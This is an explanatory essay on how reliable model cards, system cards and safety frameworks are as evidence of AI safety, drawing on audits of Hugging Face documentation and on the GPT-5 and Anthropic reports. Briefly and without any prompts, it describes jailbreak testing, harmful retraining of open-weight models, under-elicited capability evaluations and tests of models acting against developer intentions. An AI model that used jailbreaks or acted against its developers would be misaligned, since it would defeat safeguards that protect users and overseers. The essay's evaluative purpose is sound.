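# How reliable model cards are as evidence of a model's safety

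## What model cards are and when they count as evidence

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing its intended use, training, test results and limitations. The companies that build the most capable models also publish system cards, which are longer reports focused on safety testing. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on both to judge whether a model is safe, often because they cannot run the tests themselves.

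A safety property is a fact about how a model behaves or what harm it enables, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests. Developers can test specific properties like this one, but "safe" on its own is too vague to test. A model card can be good evidence for one safety property and worthless for another.

### From model cards to safety frameworks

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom then worked at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were concerned with failures like those found in commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that these systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation that came with commercial models, if any, gave buyers little warning of such problems. The proposed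 model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

The results were supposed to provide most of a model card's value. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate scores for each group of people, since a good average can hide a group for whom the model fails. In their sample card for a smile detector, the model's "smiling" predictions were wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. The card also lists reading emotions as an unsuitable use, because annotators had labelled the photos by how faces looked, not what people felt. The error rates come with 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeats of the test.

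A model card does not guarantee that a model is safe, and Mitchell and colleagues did not claim that it does. They wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and thought any standard was unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. They wanted cards to be used alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

The format spread mainly through Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, lets anyone upload and download models. Each model there has a repository, an online folder with a change history, which holds the model's documentation and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the card as the README file in that folder, made up of ordinary text under a metadata header. The header has fields for the licence, the language, the training datasets and the base model from which the developer started, and the Hub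 uses it for search filters and links. Many software libraries fill in some of these fields automatically on upload, so part of a card can exist before anyone has written about the model.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing of a model card among three roles. A developer supplies the training details and test results, a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer, an ethicist or a sociologist, writes about bias and risk, and a project organizer covers the model's uses. The template defines a risk as a socially relevant issue that the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely way for it to fail. Questions closer to the everyday meaning of safety, such as whether the model is safe for children, are in a section marked optional. Model cards are themselves optional, since Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says they "are not a requirement when publishing models".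 The section on bias, risks and limitations is the one that a reader worried about safety needs most, but Hugging Face reports that card writers in its user studies considered it the hardest to write.

System cards came later than model cards. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* traces the name to researchers at Meta and tentatively identifies the 2022 card for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as the first example. OpenAI began publishing system cards for its language models with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed. System cards differ from model cards in subject, because the product people use may consist of several models and the software around them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that decides which of the two answers each question. System cards also differ in content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)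 for its model Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, on the automation of AI research, and on the danger that the model acts against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, and it draws an overall conclusion from them.

Developers run such tests under a safety framework, a standing policy on how they test for severe risks and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of its thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the policy sets out safeguards for models that cross it. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports. These describe what a model can do, how it might cause harm and which safeguards are active, and they give the company's judgment of whether the benefits justify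 the remaining risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a report is due every three to six months.

| Document | Subject | Timing | Typical content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | One model and its files | At release; later edits are up to the developer | Intended uses, test scores, limits |
| System card | A model or product, with its safeguards | At launch, sometimes with addenda | Scores for resisting misuse, findings on severe risks |
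| Risk report | Overall risk from a developer's models | At intervals | A judgement on whether benefits justify risks |
| Safety framework | The developer's own conduct | Standing policy, with revisions | Thresholds and the safeguards that go with them |

A framework is therefore evidence about what a company plans to do, and contains no measurement of any model. In practice the labels are used loosely. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a model card for an image classifier among system cards and their addenda. The European Union's AI Act and a California law require developers to disclose safety risks, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that these duties fall mainly on models above a very high threshold of training computation. The card for a typical upload to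 the Hub contains whatever its author chose to include.

### From a claim to a belief about safety

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards, argues that longer reports matter less than "a more disciplined public chain between evidence and claim". Every link in that chain has to hold for a card to count as evidence of a model's safety. The card has to make a specific claim about the safety property in question, and that claim has to have been true when the developer ran the test. The claim also has to be still current, apply to the files or system that people actually use, and support the conclusion that the reader draws from it.

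The most obvious failure is a missing claim, as when a card gives the model's licence and a code sample but nothing about risks. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) audited 32,111 Hugging Face cards to see which sections developers fill in.

A model card can also include claims that have no content. *Templated* text is wording that comes from a form or tool and would read the same for many models. ABC Global Center's *Model Card Template*, which a research centre adapted from Hugging Face's, includes ready-made advice that users should know "the risks, biases and limitations of the model", but names none. Developers also write empty sentences themselves. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and leave out how anyone tested for this, what went wrong, and under what kind of attack. Nobody could show such a sentence to be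 false, which suggests it is too vague to be evidence.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 against known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its refusals. It inserted them into requests that GPT-5 ought to refuse and used another model to grade the answers. GPT-5's reasoning model avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time on prompts about non-violent crime. This claim is specific enough that a reader knows what the test was and could, in principle, try to repeat it.

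Whether the figure was true is a separate question. A claim is *contradicted* when measurement shows it to be wrong. For example, a card might report 92% accuracy on a public test, while an outsider running the same model files on that test gets 81%. The cause may be dishonesty, a mistake, or a difference in setup that the card omits, and in each case the reader has reason to distrust the number. The GPT-5 result depends on a grading model, which can make mistakes. On a different test, of factual accuracy, OpenAI's grader agreed with human judges 75% of the time, though OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Chance also matters when a test is small. A model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of giving none in 100 independent trials.

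Even if the 99.5% score is right, it applies only to the reasoning model. The fast model scored 93.4% on the same jailbreak prompts, so its unsafe share was 6.6%, about thirteen times the reasoning model's 0.5%. A router chooses between the two, so a ChatGPT user may be talking to either. OpenAI did not rerun the safety tests on a more powerful setting of the reasoning model because it judged the existing results to be "strong proxies". That judgement may well be correct, but it is still an inference from tests on a different setting. The problem is more common on the Hub, where people constantly publish modified copies of other people's models, and a test result for the original does not automatically apply to the copy.

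Time can break the connection even when the card began with the right model. Documentation drift is the growing mismatch that arises when an artifact changes and its documentation does not, and a *stale* claim is one that describes some version other than the one in use. Mitchell and colleagues gave an early illustration with TOXICITY, a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By version 5 the developers had largely evened this out, so a card that paired the old scores with the new program would be stale. (It would make the program look worse than it was. Staleness can mislead in either direction.)

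Hosted products change faster than files because the company can alter them without anyone downloading anything. OpenAI trains GPT-5's router continuously on signals from users, and according to the system card, figures for older live models may differ from those published at launch. When OpenAI opened a web page for continuing safety results, it explained that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. For files, the Hub has a metadata field where an author can point to a model's newer version. This is only a partial remedy, because the author has to fill in the field and the old text stays as it was.

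The last failure is an *unsupported* claim, where the evidence does not justify the conclusion. It is the easiest to miss because every sentence in the card can be true. The GPT-5 jailbreak test used known jailbreaks, so a score of 99.5% is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. Another test in the same card, of plain requests for forbidden content, had become so easy that recent models scored almost perfectly. OpenAI wrote that this test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing it. A near-perfect score on it, though accurate, would not show that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor.

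A low score on a test for dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not draw it out. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the version history of its safety framework that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing abilities out, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Even so, a failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, and it is weaker evidence when the testers leave out such techniques.

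### How far a claim should move a belief

A claim that survives all of this may still deserve little weight, because the card of an unsafe model might have contained it too. The likelihood ratio captures the point. It is how much more probable a statement is if the model is safe than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(statement, if the model is safe) ÷ P(statement, if the model is unsafe)

"Safe" here is shorthand for having one particular safety property. To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply by the ratio.

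Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe models come with a claim that the developer tested the model for help with weapons and found none. The ratio is 80 ÷ 40 = 2, so a reader who starts out 50% confident that a model is safe goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Counting models gives the same answer, since among 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 120 carry the claim and 80 of those are safe. If a disclaimer appears on 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 50%, which is why templated text is useless as evidence even when it is true.

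The absence of a safety claim is also evidence. In the first example, 20% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones lack the claim, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers a 50% probability of safety to 25%. But this works only where safe models would usually have the claim. On a platform where most authors write almost nothing, a missing risk section reflects authors' habits more than the model's safety.

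The reader's starting belief matters more than people tend to expect. With the same ratio of 2, a reader who thought a model only 10% likely to be safe ends at about 18%. Two independent claims that each have a ratio of 2 would together raise a 50% belief to 80%, but two claims from the same developer are seldom independent. An author willing to overstate one result may overstate the next, and someone who copied the first claim from a form probably copied the second as well.

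The claim would be stronger evidence if it were harder to make about an unsafe model. If outside checks cut the share of unsafe models carrying it from 40% to 10%, while 80% of safe models still carried it, the ratio of the safe share to the unsafe share would rise from 2 to 8, and a 50% belief that the model is safe would rise to 89%. Signed model cards serve the same purpose, since Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) observe in *LAMINATOR* that ordinary cards assume the provider is honest. Real values for these percentages are hard to find, but the ratio is still useful because it directs attention to how often a developer with an unsafe model would have made the same claim.

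### Why admissions can weigh more than assurances

Developers would often make a favourable claim even if their model were unsafe, because they gain from looking careful either way. They have little reason to announce a flaw that does not exist, so a flaw they do announce is probably real. Suppose 30% of developers whose new model got worse on some test report the decline, and 1% of the others report one by mistake. A report is then 30 times as likely if the model did get worse than if it didn't. A reader who thought a decline was 50% likely before seeing the report should now be about 97% sure of it.

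In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that the fast model did worse than its predecessor GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content on a harder set of conversations resembling real use. It described both declines as statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would readily explain. It added that its researchers had looked at the sexual content and judged it to be of low severity. The reported declines are more credible than that judgement because they count against OpenAI's own product. The judgement favours the company, so it should be treated with more caution, though it may be right.

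Anthropic's version history also mixes admissions with favourable findings. In October 2024 the company listed the ways it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year. Besides the gaps in technique, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy required. It concluded that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. A notice from February 2026 is more telling because the admission bears directly on the favourable finding. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so the finding may stand, but it is a judgement call.

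Some admissions deserve less weight as evidence. Admitting to a three-day delay does a developer no harm, and a few small admissions can make the larger claims around them more believable. An admission may also serve the developer's interests in a less obvious way. OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability to GPT-5's reasoning model, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. This was probably caution, but warning that a product may be dangerously capable also advertises its capability to customers. A disclaimer that appears on every card reveals nothing about a particular model.

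When a developer admits something specific and damaging, the good results in the same document also become somewhat more credible. The main worry about a good result is that the developer ran several tests and published only the flattering ones, which is less likely if it also publishes bad results. How much more credible the good results become depends on the size of the admission. A company that reports a modest decline in one content category has shown that it will publish modest declines, but readers still have to guess what it would do with a result that threatened the launch.

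## The audit of 32,111 Hugging Face cards

A reader can weigh only the admissions a developer has written down, and most people who publish models on Hugging Face write very little about what could go wrong. The standard evidence is *What's documented in AI?*, for which Weixin Liang of Stanford, Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face and several colleagues collected the documentation of every public model on the Hub as of 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 model repositories they found, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. The paper's text gives 44.2%, which does not match its own counts. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

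Many of the 32,111 cards had little in them. The researchers checked each one for the sections Hugging Face recommends and compared the whole set with the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 by downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental Impact | 2.0% | 9% |

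These percentages leave out models with no card. If we include them, only about 7% of models on the Hub had a limitations section. The most popular models were more likely to have one, but 61 of the top 100 did not. The journal version, Liang, Rajani and colleagues' *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), adds that only 20% of the top 100 cards and 10.2% of the top 500 had every recommended section. Organisations documented limitations more thoroughly than individuals.

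The fill rates limit how much a missing Limitations section can show about a model's safety. Suppose half of all models have some safety property, and only their cards ever include the section, which is the assumption that makes its absence most informative. At the overall fill rate of 17.4%, 34.8% of the safe models would have the section. Its absence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.65, which lowers a 50% belief in a model's safety to 39%. At the top-100 fill rate of 39%, its absence would lower the belief to 18%. The true effects must be smaller, since some unsafe models have the section too. A missing Limitations section is therefore close to meaningless on an obscure model, but it could mean something on a very popular one.

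Between 2020 and 2022, the share of cards with a Limitations section fell by about 0.28 percentage points a week after adjusting for the type of model, while the share with a Training section rose. Liang's team interpreted this as an "increasing reluctance to address the limitations of models". But the number of repositories was doubling every 22 weeks, and an influx of new authors who wrote short cards would have lowered the share even if existing authors had not changed their habits. The analysis adjusted for the type of model but not the type of author, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

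### What counted as a filled section

The audit used a program, rather than people reading all 32,111 cards, to sort the cards' sections into categories taken from Hugging Face's template. The program searched each section's heading and text for keywords. It needed the text because some headings don't describe what the section contains. For instance, a section called "Model Trained Using AutoTrain" reports carbon emissions, and the program could file it under Environmental Impact because the text mentioned CO2.

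The program found a category for 89.51% of all sections. The paper treats this as validation of the method, but a program that put every section in the wrong category would score 100% on the same measure. Someone would have to check a sample by hand to learn how often the categories were right, and the paper describes no such check.

Even a correct label shows only that a section is present. A sentence claiming that a model has no known biases would count as much as a page of careful tests. The audit also did not include running any models to check their published scores.

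The researchers analysed the wording with software that groups similar sentences into topics. Among the Limitations sections, 30.1% discussed weaknesses in the training data, 27.2% discussed weaknesses of the model itself, and 11.6% contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. In the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the Limitations sections had a disclaimer and about half discussed the data or the model. Only 26.9% of Evaluation sections contained recognisable results, but that figure is probably too low because the team removed tables before the analysis, and developers tend to put their scores in tables.

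Reading cards by hand reveals empty or mismatched sections that a keyword search can miss. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) sorted a random sample of 378 Hugging Face cards from July 2022. About 52% of the cards had a heading for intended use, but more than half of those headings (31% of all cards) had nothing under them. More than half of the headings for training data were also empty. In 21.6% of cards, the content under the heading for the model's basic details did not match the heading.

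Ethical considerations and caveats and recommendations each appeared in one card, or 0.3% of the sample. Three months later, 17.4% of cards had a Limitations section, but much of the gap probably comes from how Lang Oreamuno's team sorted the content. They used the section names that Mitchell and colleagues had originally proposed, so a remark about limitations under "intended use" would not have counted as a caveat.

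Judging quality is harder still. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) examined 132 documents for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, 50 from Hugging Face and the rest from GitHub and companies. They first tried to rate how accurately and clearly each document described its model, but the raters disagreed too often, so they instead used 22 yes/no questions about whether a topic appeared at all. Even by this lenient standard, 18 of the 22 topics appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Uses to avoid were named in 32%, bias or ethics was discussed in 35%, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave a measurement of one. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias.

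Cards with very different amounts of detail could also get the same "yes". One got a "yes" on what inputs the model was built for just by calling it a Dutch language model. It didn't say whether the model could handle news, reviews or social media posts. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people in images, also got a "yes", but it gave details that a buyer of security cameras could use. It specified the exact image size and warned that the model might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and people in dark scenes.

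### Text that software writes

Environmental Impact was one of only two sections that became more common over time, and it did so because software was writing it. Of the 639 cards with the section, 542 matched the standard wording of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two Hugging Face tools that train a model for the user and write part of the card. The other 97 made up 0.3% of the 32,111 cards.

The automatic sections have some value. The tool runs the training itself, so it can add an emissions figure for the particular model to the templated text. It has no comparable way to measure whether the finished model gives dangerous advice, so a risk section written by software contains templated text with no measurement behind it.

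Automatic text has since spread. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which of 1.86 million models on the Hub were derivatives of others, meaning versions that someone had trained further, compressed or otherwise adapted. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent model's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The share of machine-written cards is presumably higher, since not every tool labels its output.

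Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, came across the same thing by counting words. They downloaded 1.58 million README files from a snapshot of December 2025. Once they had removed words like "the", the most frequent words were "information" and "needed", with "optional" in fourth place. These almost certainly come from "More Information Needed", the placeholder in Hugging Face's blank template. "Limitations" was in the top 20 as well, but with so many unfilled templates in the collection, that is no sign that people were writing about limitations. (The pair also threw out 14 files, totalling 56.5 gigabytes, in which the uploader had put the model's weights where the documentation should go.)

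### An experiment with 42 models

Liang's team also tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. From the 5,000 most downloaded models, they picked 42 that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

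As a control group, they chose 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged. They measured weekly downloads for three weeks before and three weeks after each upload, then compared the change in the treated models with that in the control group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes downloads for all models at once.

In the second batch, downloads of the treated models rose by 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, and the control group showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by only 2.2% for treated models and 2.4% for controls. The researchers' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the control models went through the same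 holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the rise. The paper calls the effect moderate, but one positive result and one null result support a more tentative conclusion.

For judging safety, the 40 minutes may be the more useful finding. Nobody can test a model properly in that time, so the cards presumably drew on existing papers, code and descriptions. They were still three times as long as the average card on the Hub. Bhat and colleagues also found that Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards in their sample on the creators' behalf. A long, orderly card takes little work to produce whether or not the model is safe, so its length and tidiness are poor evidence of safety. The new cards may have attracted users, but the models' weights had not changed.

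### What has improved since 2022

More models now have a card. Four counts of the whole Hub are similar enough in method to compare. The first, by Lang Oreamuno's team, left out empty cards. The others are from the Liang audit, Laufer and colleagues, and Bajcsy and Keyrouz.

| Snapshot | Models on the Hub | Share with a card | Models without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | 55,280 | 39.6% | 33,378 |
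| October 2022 | 74,970 | 42.8% | 42,859 |
| 2025 | 1.86 million | 67.0% | about 613,000 |
| December 2025 | 2.31 million | 67.3% | 753,881 |

The rise from about 40% to 67% is real but seems to have levelled off, and the Hub grew so fast that the number of undocumented models is many times what it was. Some of the rise must be due to tools that write cards automatically. The 2025 figures include cards with almost nothing in them, the shortest of which is 11 characters long.

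Card length is harder to compare across years. The average in 2022 was 191 words, and Laufer and colleagues report an average of 436 and a median of 238. A few very long cards, one of them 2.8 million words, inflate their average, while the 2022 figure excludes tables and code. No one has published a median for 2022 that would show whether the typical card has grown.

Another weakness of whole-site counts is that they mostly describe models that hardly anyone uses. Of the 2.94 million models in a 2026 snapshot, only 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. Two studies from that year concentrate on models with some following. One of them, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), started with 2.67 million models and dropped those that were new, small or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. Cards for the top tenth by downloads had a median of 451 words, compared with 234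 for the bottom 80%. The two groups overlapped a lot, so if one card is picked at random from each, the popular model's card will be longer only about 65% of the time. Because the study is observational, we can't tell from it whether good cards attract users or successful developers have more time to write.

Longer cards do not necessarily contain more about risk, and the 31 features Wu measured did not include a section on limitations. The team ran a keyword check on 18 popular cards and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. But the median length of these 18 cards was over 1,000 words, more than twice the median for popular models, so two thirds probably overstates the share of popular models whose cards include such text.

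The other study of models in use measures safety fields, but with an unreliable instrument. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated an AI bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. This is a machine-readable inventory of a model's datasets, licence, limitations and so on. The generator, an open-source tool from the software-security group OWASP, gave the models an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100, but 20 of the 100 points are for items that every inventory had, such as a serial number. The part that corresponds to a model card is worth 30 points, and the average model scored about 6.

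By this count, 16.74% of the models had information on technical limitations and 9.76% had an assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) went beyond placeholder text. The tool found no statement of intended use and no ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models. It must have missed some, because Wu and colleagues describe sections on intended use, misuse and bias in the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The figures for limitations and safety are therefore probably too low as well, by an unknown amount.

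Nobody has repeated the 2022 audit with the same method, so whether developers now write more about limitations is an open question. The 17.4% from 2022 and the 16.74% from almost four years later aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of cards and the second is a share of moderately popular models, with or without a card. They also come from different detection programs. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. This does not mean that evaluation went from 15% to 90% of cards in three years, because 100 cards spanning different types and sizes of model don't represent the whole Hub, and a grader reading for content finds things that a keyword search misses.

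Comparisons within a single study are safer because any measurement fault affects both groups. In the bill-of-materials data, 49% of models with a cited paper and a declared dataset also had some information on limitations, against 7% of models with neither. Developers who document one thing tend to document others. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found a similar link in 7,902 Hugging Face projects, where developers who reported evaluations were also more likely to document risks. The exception was 789 models that scored well on the platform's largest competitive leaderboard. Their developers were less accountable, even though a high ranking is one reason people choose a model.

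## Safety sections in the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. These are general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download and modify. All but two had a model card, compared with about two thirds of all models on the Hub. Omissions in these cards affect many people, because the 200 most popular models of all kinds account for 49.6% of downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

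| What the developer provides | Models | Share of the 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy lists what the developer forbids people to do with the model. It is poor evidence of how the model behaves, because a ban on designing weapons doesn't show whether the model would help someone design one. The 21.2% figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 96 of the 500, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would raise the share to 40.4%.

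The 75.2% with safety-specific fields looks much better, but it probably comes from a keyword search with serious faults.

### What the keywords picked up

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains. Chae and colleagues drew up keywords for each risk and counted a model under that risk if its documentation contained at least one of them. Information security had the most models, with 288, followed by CBRN with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

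The keywords are too broad, which explains the implausible result that more developers write about weapons of mass destruction than about bias. NIST calls the weapons category "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and its keywords include any word beginning with "capabilit". A developer who mentions a model's "strong reasoning capabilities" therefore counts as addressing weapons. The same phrase counts towards information security, whose keywords include "capabilities" and "availability". "Synthetic" and "child" count as mentions of obscene content, and a note on setting up a Python environment would count under environmental impacts. Even "bias" is ambiguous, since engineers also use the word for a type of parameter in a neural network.

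The paper doesn't report a hand check of the matches, so readers can't tell how many of the 256 cards discuss weapons at all. It also doesn't define "safety-specific fields". The 376 models are probably those with at least one keyword, in which case the share with real safety content is lower than 75.2%. This error would make the cards look more informative about safety than they are, so the paper's thesis that they contain too little about it may well be right even though the counts are unreliable.

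A search of cards can also miss safety work that a developer published elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) scored 26 code-writing models on how well their developers document ethical sourcing, including matters such as consent, pay and emissions. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on the cards alone, and 2.82 when the researchers also followed the cards' references to papers, dataset pages and code repositories. Developers can just as easily put safety tests in a separate paper, although the study covered ethical sourcing rather than safety.

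A thin model card can be misleading, as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models show. Their Hugging Face cards had one of the lowest average scores in that study, at 0.87. But OpenAI also published a longer safety document on its website, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and a separate paper on what happens when someone deliberately retrains the models to be harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviewed the ten most-downloaded families of text models released between January and October 2025, and found that gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported testing this.

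### House style

The developer was a better predictor of how much safety language a card contained than the model's popularity or technical characteristics. Among the 12 developers with the most models in the sample, Meta and Google used many of the keywords in their cards and Qwen used few. Chae and colleagues also converted the text of each card into numbers that represent its meaning and plotted the results, and cards from the same developer tended to appear close together. The plot is weaker evidence than the keyword totals because a company's cards share product names, code samples and licence wording, so they would probably cluster even if their safety sections had nothing in common.

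Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more careful method. They had a language model answer five increasingly demanding questions about each document and quote the passage that supported each "yes". In the scores for model cards alone, models from the same family never differed by more than 0.65 points, while the family averages ranged from 0.87 to 2.58.

Chae and colleagues found that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01), whichever type of curve they fitted. For a straight line, that means a correlation weaker than 0.1.

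This does not necessarily conflict with the 2022 audit of the whole Hub, in which cards for the top 100 models were more than twice as likely as the average card to have a Limitations section. All 500 models here are popular, so comparing them with each other leaves out obscure ones, where the difference is likely to be largest. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since nearly a fifth of it is Qwen models.

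The researchers conclude that user demand does not drive documentation. Their data fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because in a keyword count a long disclaimer scores higher than a short, careful test report. Users may favor models with good documentation that the count misses.

House style can make the presence of a safety section no evidence of a model's safety (a likelihood ratio of 1). Suppose one company puts a risk section on every card and another never does. The section then shows only which company made the model, which the reader already knew. A break with house style would be more informative. If a company had published jailbreak scores for its last six models but not for the seventh, it might have been in a hurry, but it would be more likely to omit the scores if they were bad.

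Interviews with developers show how this uniformity comes about. For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms. One said his team wrote a disclaimer and pasted it into every card it produced, so that people would know "we are not liable for anything".

### Warnings and test results

The more damaging criticism in Chae and colleagues concerns disclaimers with no test behind them. The researchers call these claims non-operational, meaning that a reader can't reproduce them or act on them. They report no count of such claims, so their view of how common these are is an impression from reading cards.

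Tang and colleagues reproduce a typical example, with identifying details removed. It includes warnings that the model may generate hateful language, contain stereotypes and personal information, and produce irrelevant output. These warnings apply to practically every language model. "May generate harmful content" would be correct whether a model does so once in a million answers or in every other answer.

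An operational claim might read like this (the details are invented):

> We tested checkpoint 1.2, uploaded on 3 March 2026, on the 200 harmful requests in test set H, at default settings and with no outside filter. It complied with 14 when we asked directly, 61 when we framed the request as role-play, and 118 when we built up to the request over five messages. Two people graded every answer.

Someone else can download that checkpoint, repeat the test and check the figures. A company planning a public chatbot would learn that the model's failure rate is 59% in long conversations, against 7% for direct requests, and could limit conversation length or add a filter. Because the test used 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval around the 7% runs from about 4% to 11%, so a later version that scored 9% would not clearly be worse. The claim could still be false, but a developer who wanted to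 hide an unsafe model would have to invent numbers that others could check.

With open-weight models, even this claim is incomplete, because it applies only to the original weights and users can change them. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by people other than their inventors, the best defences against harmful retraining have withstood only several hundred training steps. A much longer attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A 7% failure rate on the original weights is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

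Developers reported no test of harmful modification for nine of the ten families in that review, although six of the ten developers mentioned filtering or choosing training data for safety. In the review, "no mention" does not rule out a safeguard that the developer used but did not report. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) later found the same scarcity in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 families released from 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. Casper co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

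Some developers write vague warnings because they don't know how to do better. An academic developer told Tang and colleagues that people who build models are not necessarily trained to evaluate their risks and "don't really know where to start". His team had informally tried to provoke bad answers, but without a systematic process they could only warn that models like theirs tend to make things up. Others have commercial reasons. One developer asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another, at a startup, believed that benchmarks for bias and false statements existed, but his company put efficiency first because efficiency sells.

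The most thorough risk section that the researchers reproduce came from a team with organisational support. The developers gave their model photographs of people and asked it to write each person's résumé, dating profile and an account of a recent arrest, then analysed the results for bias, particularly by gender and race. They also disclosed that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked. So a good safety section is partly a sign that the developers had money and staff. A vague warning is almost no evidence either way when it comes from two hobbyists, but when it comes from a company with its own safety team, it raises the question of what the team found. These interviews can't show how common each motive is, since the 17 developers volunteered for a study of documentation and probably care about it more than most.

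### Where the safety behaviour came from

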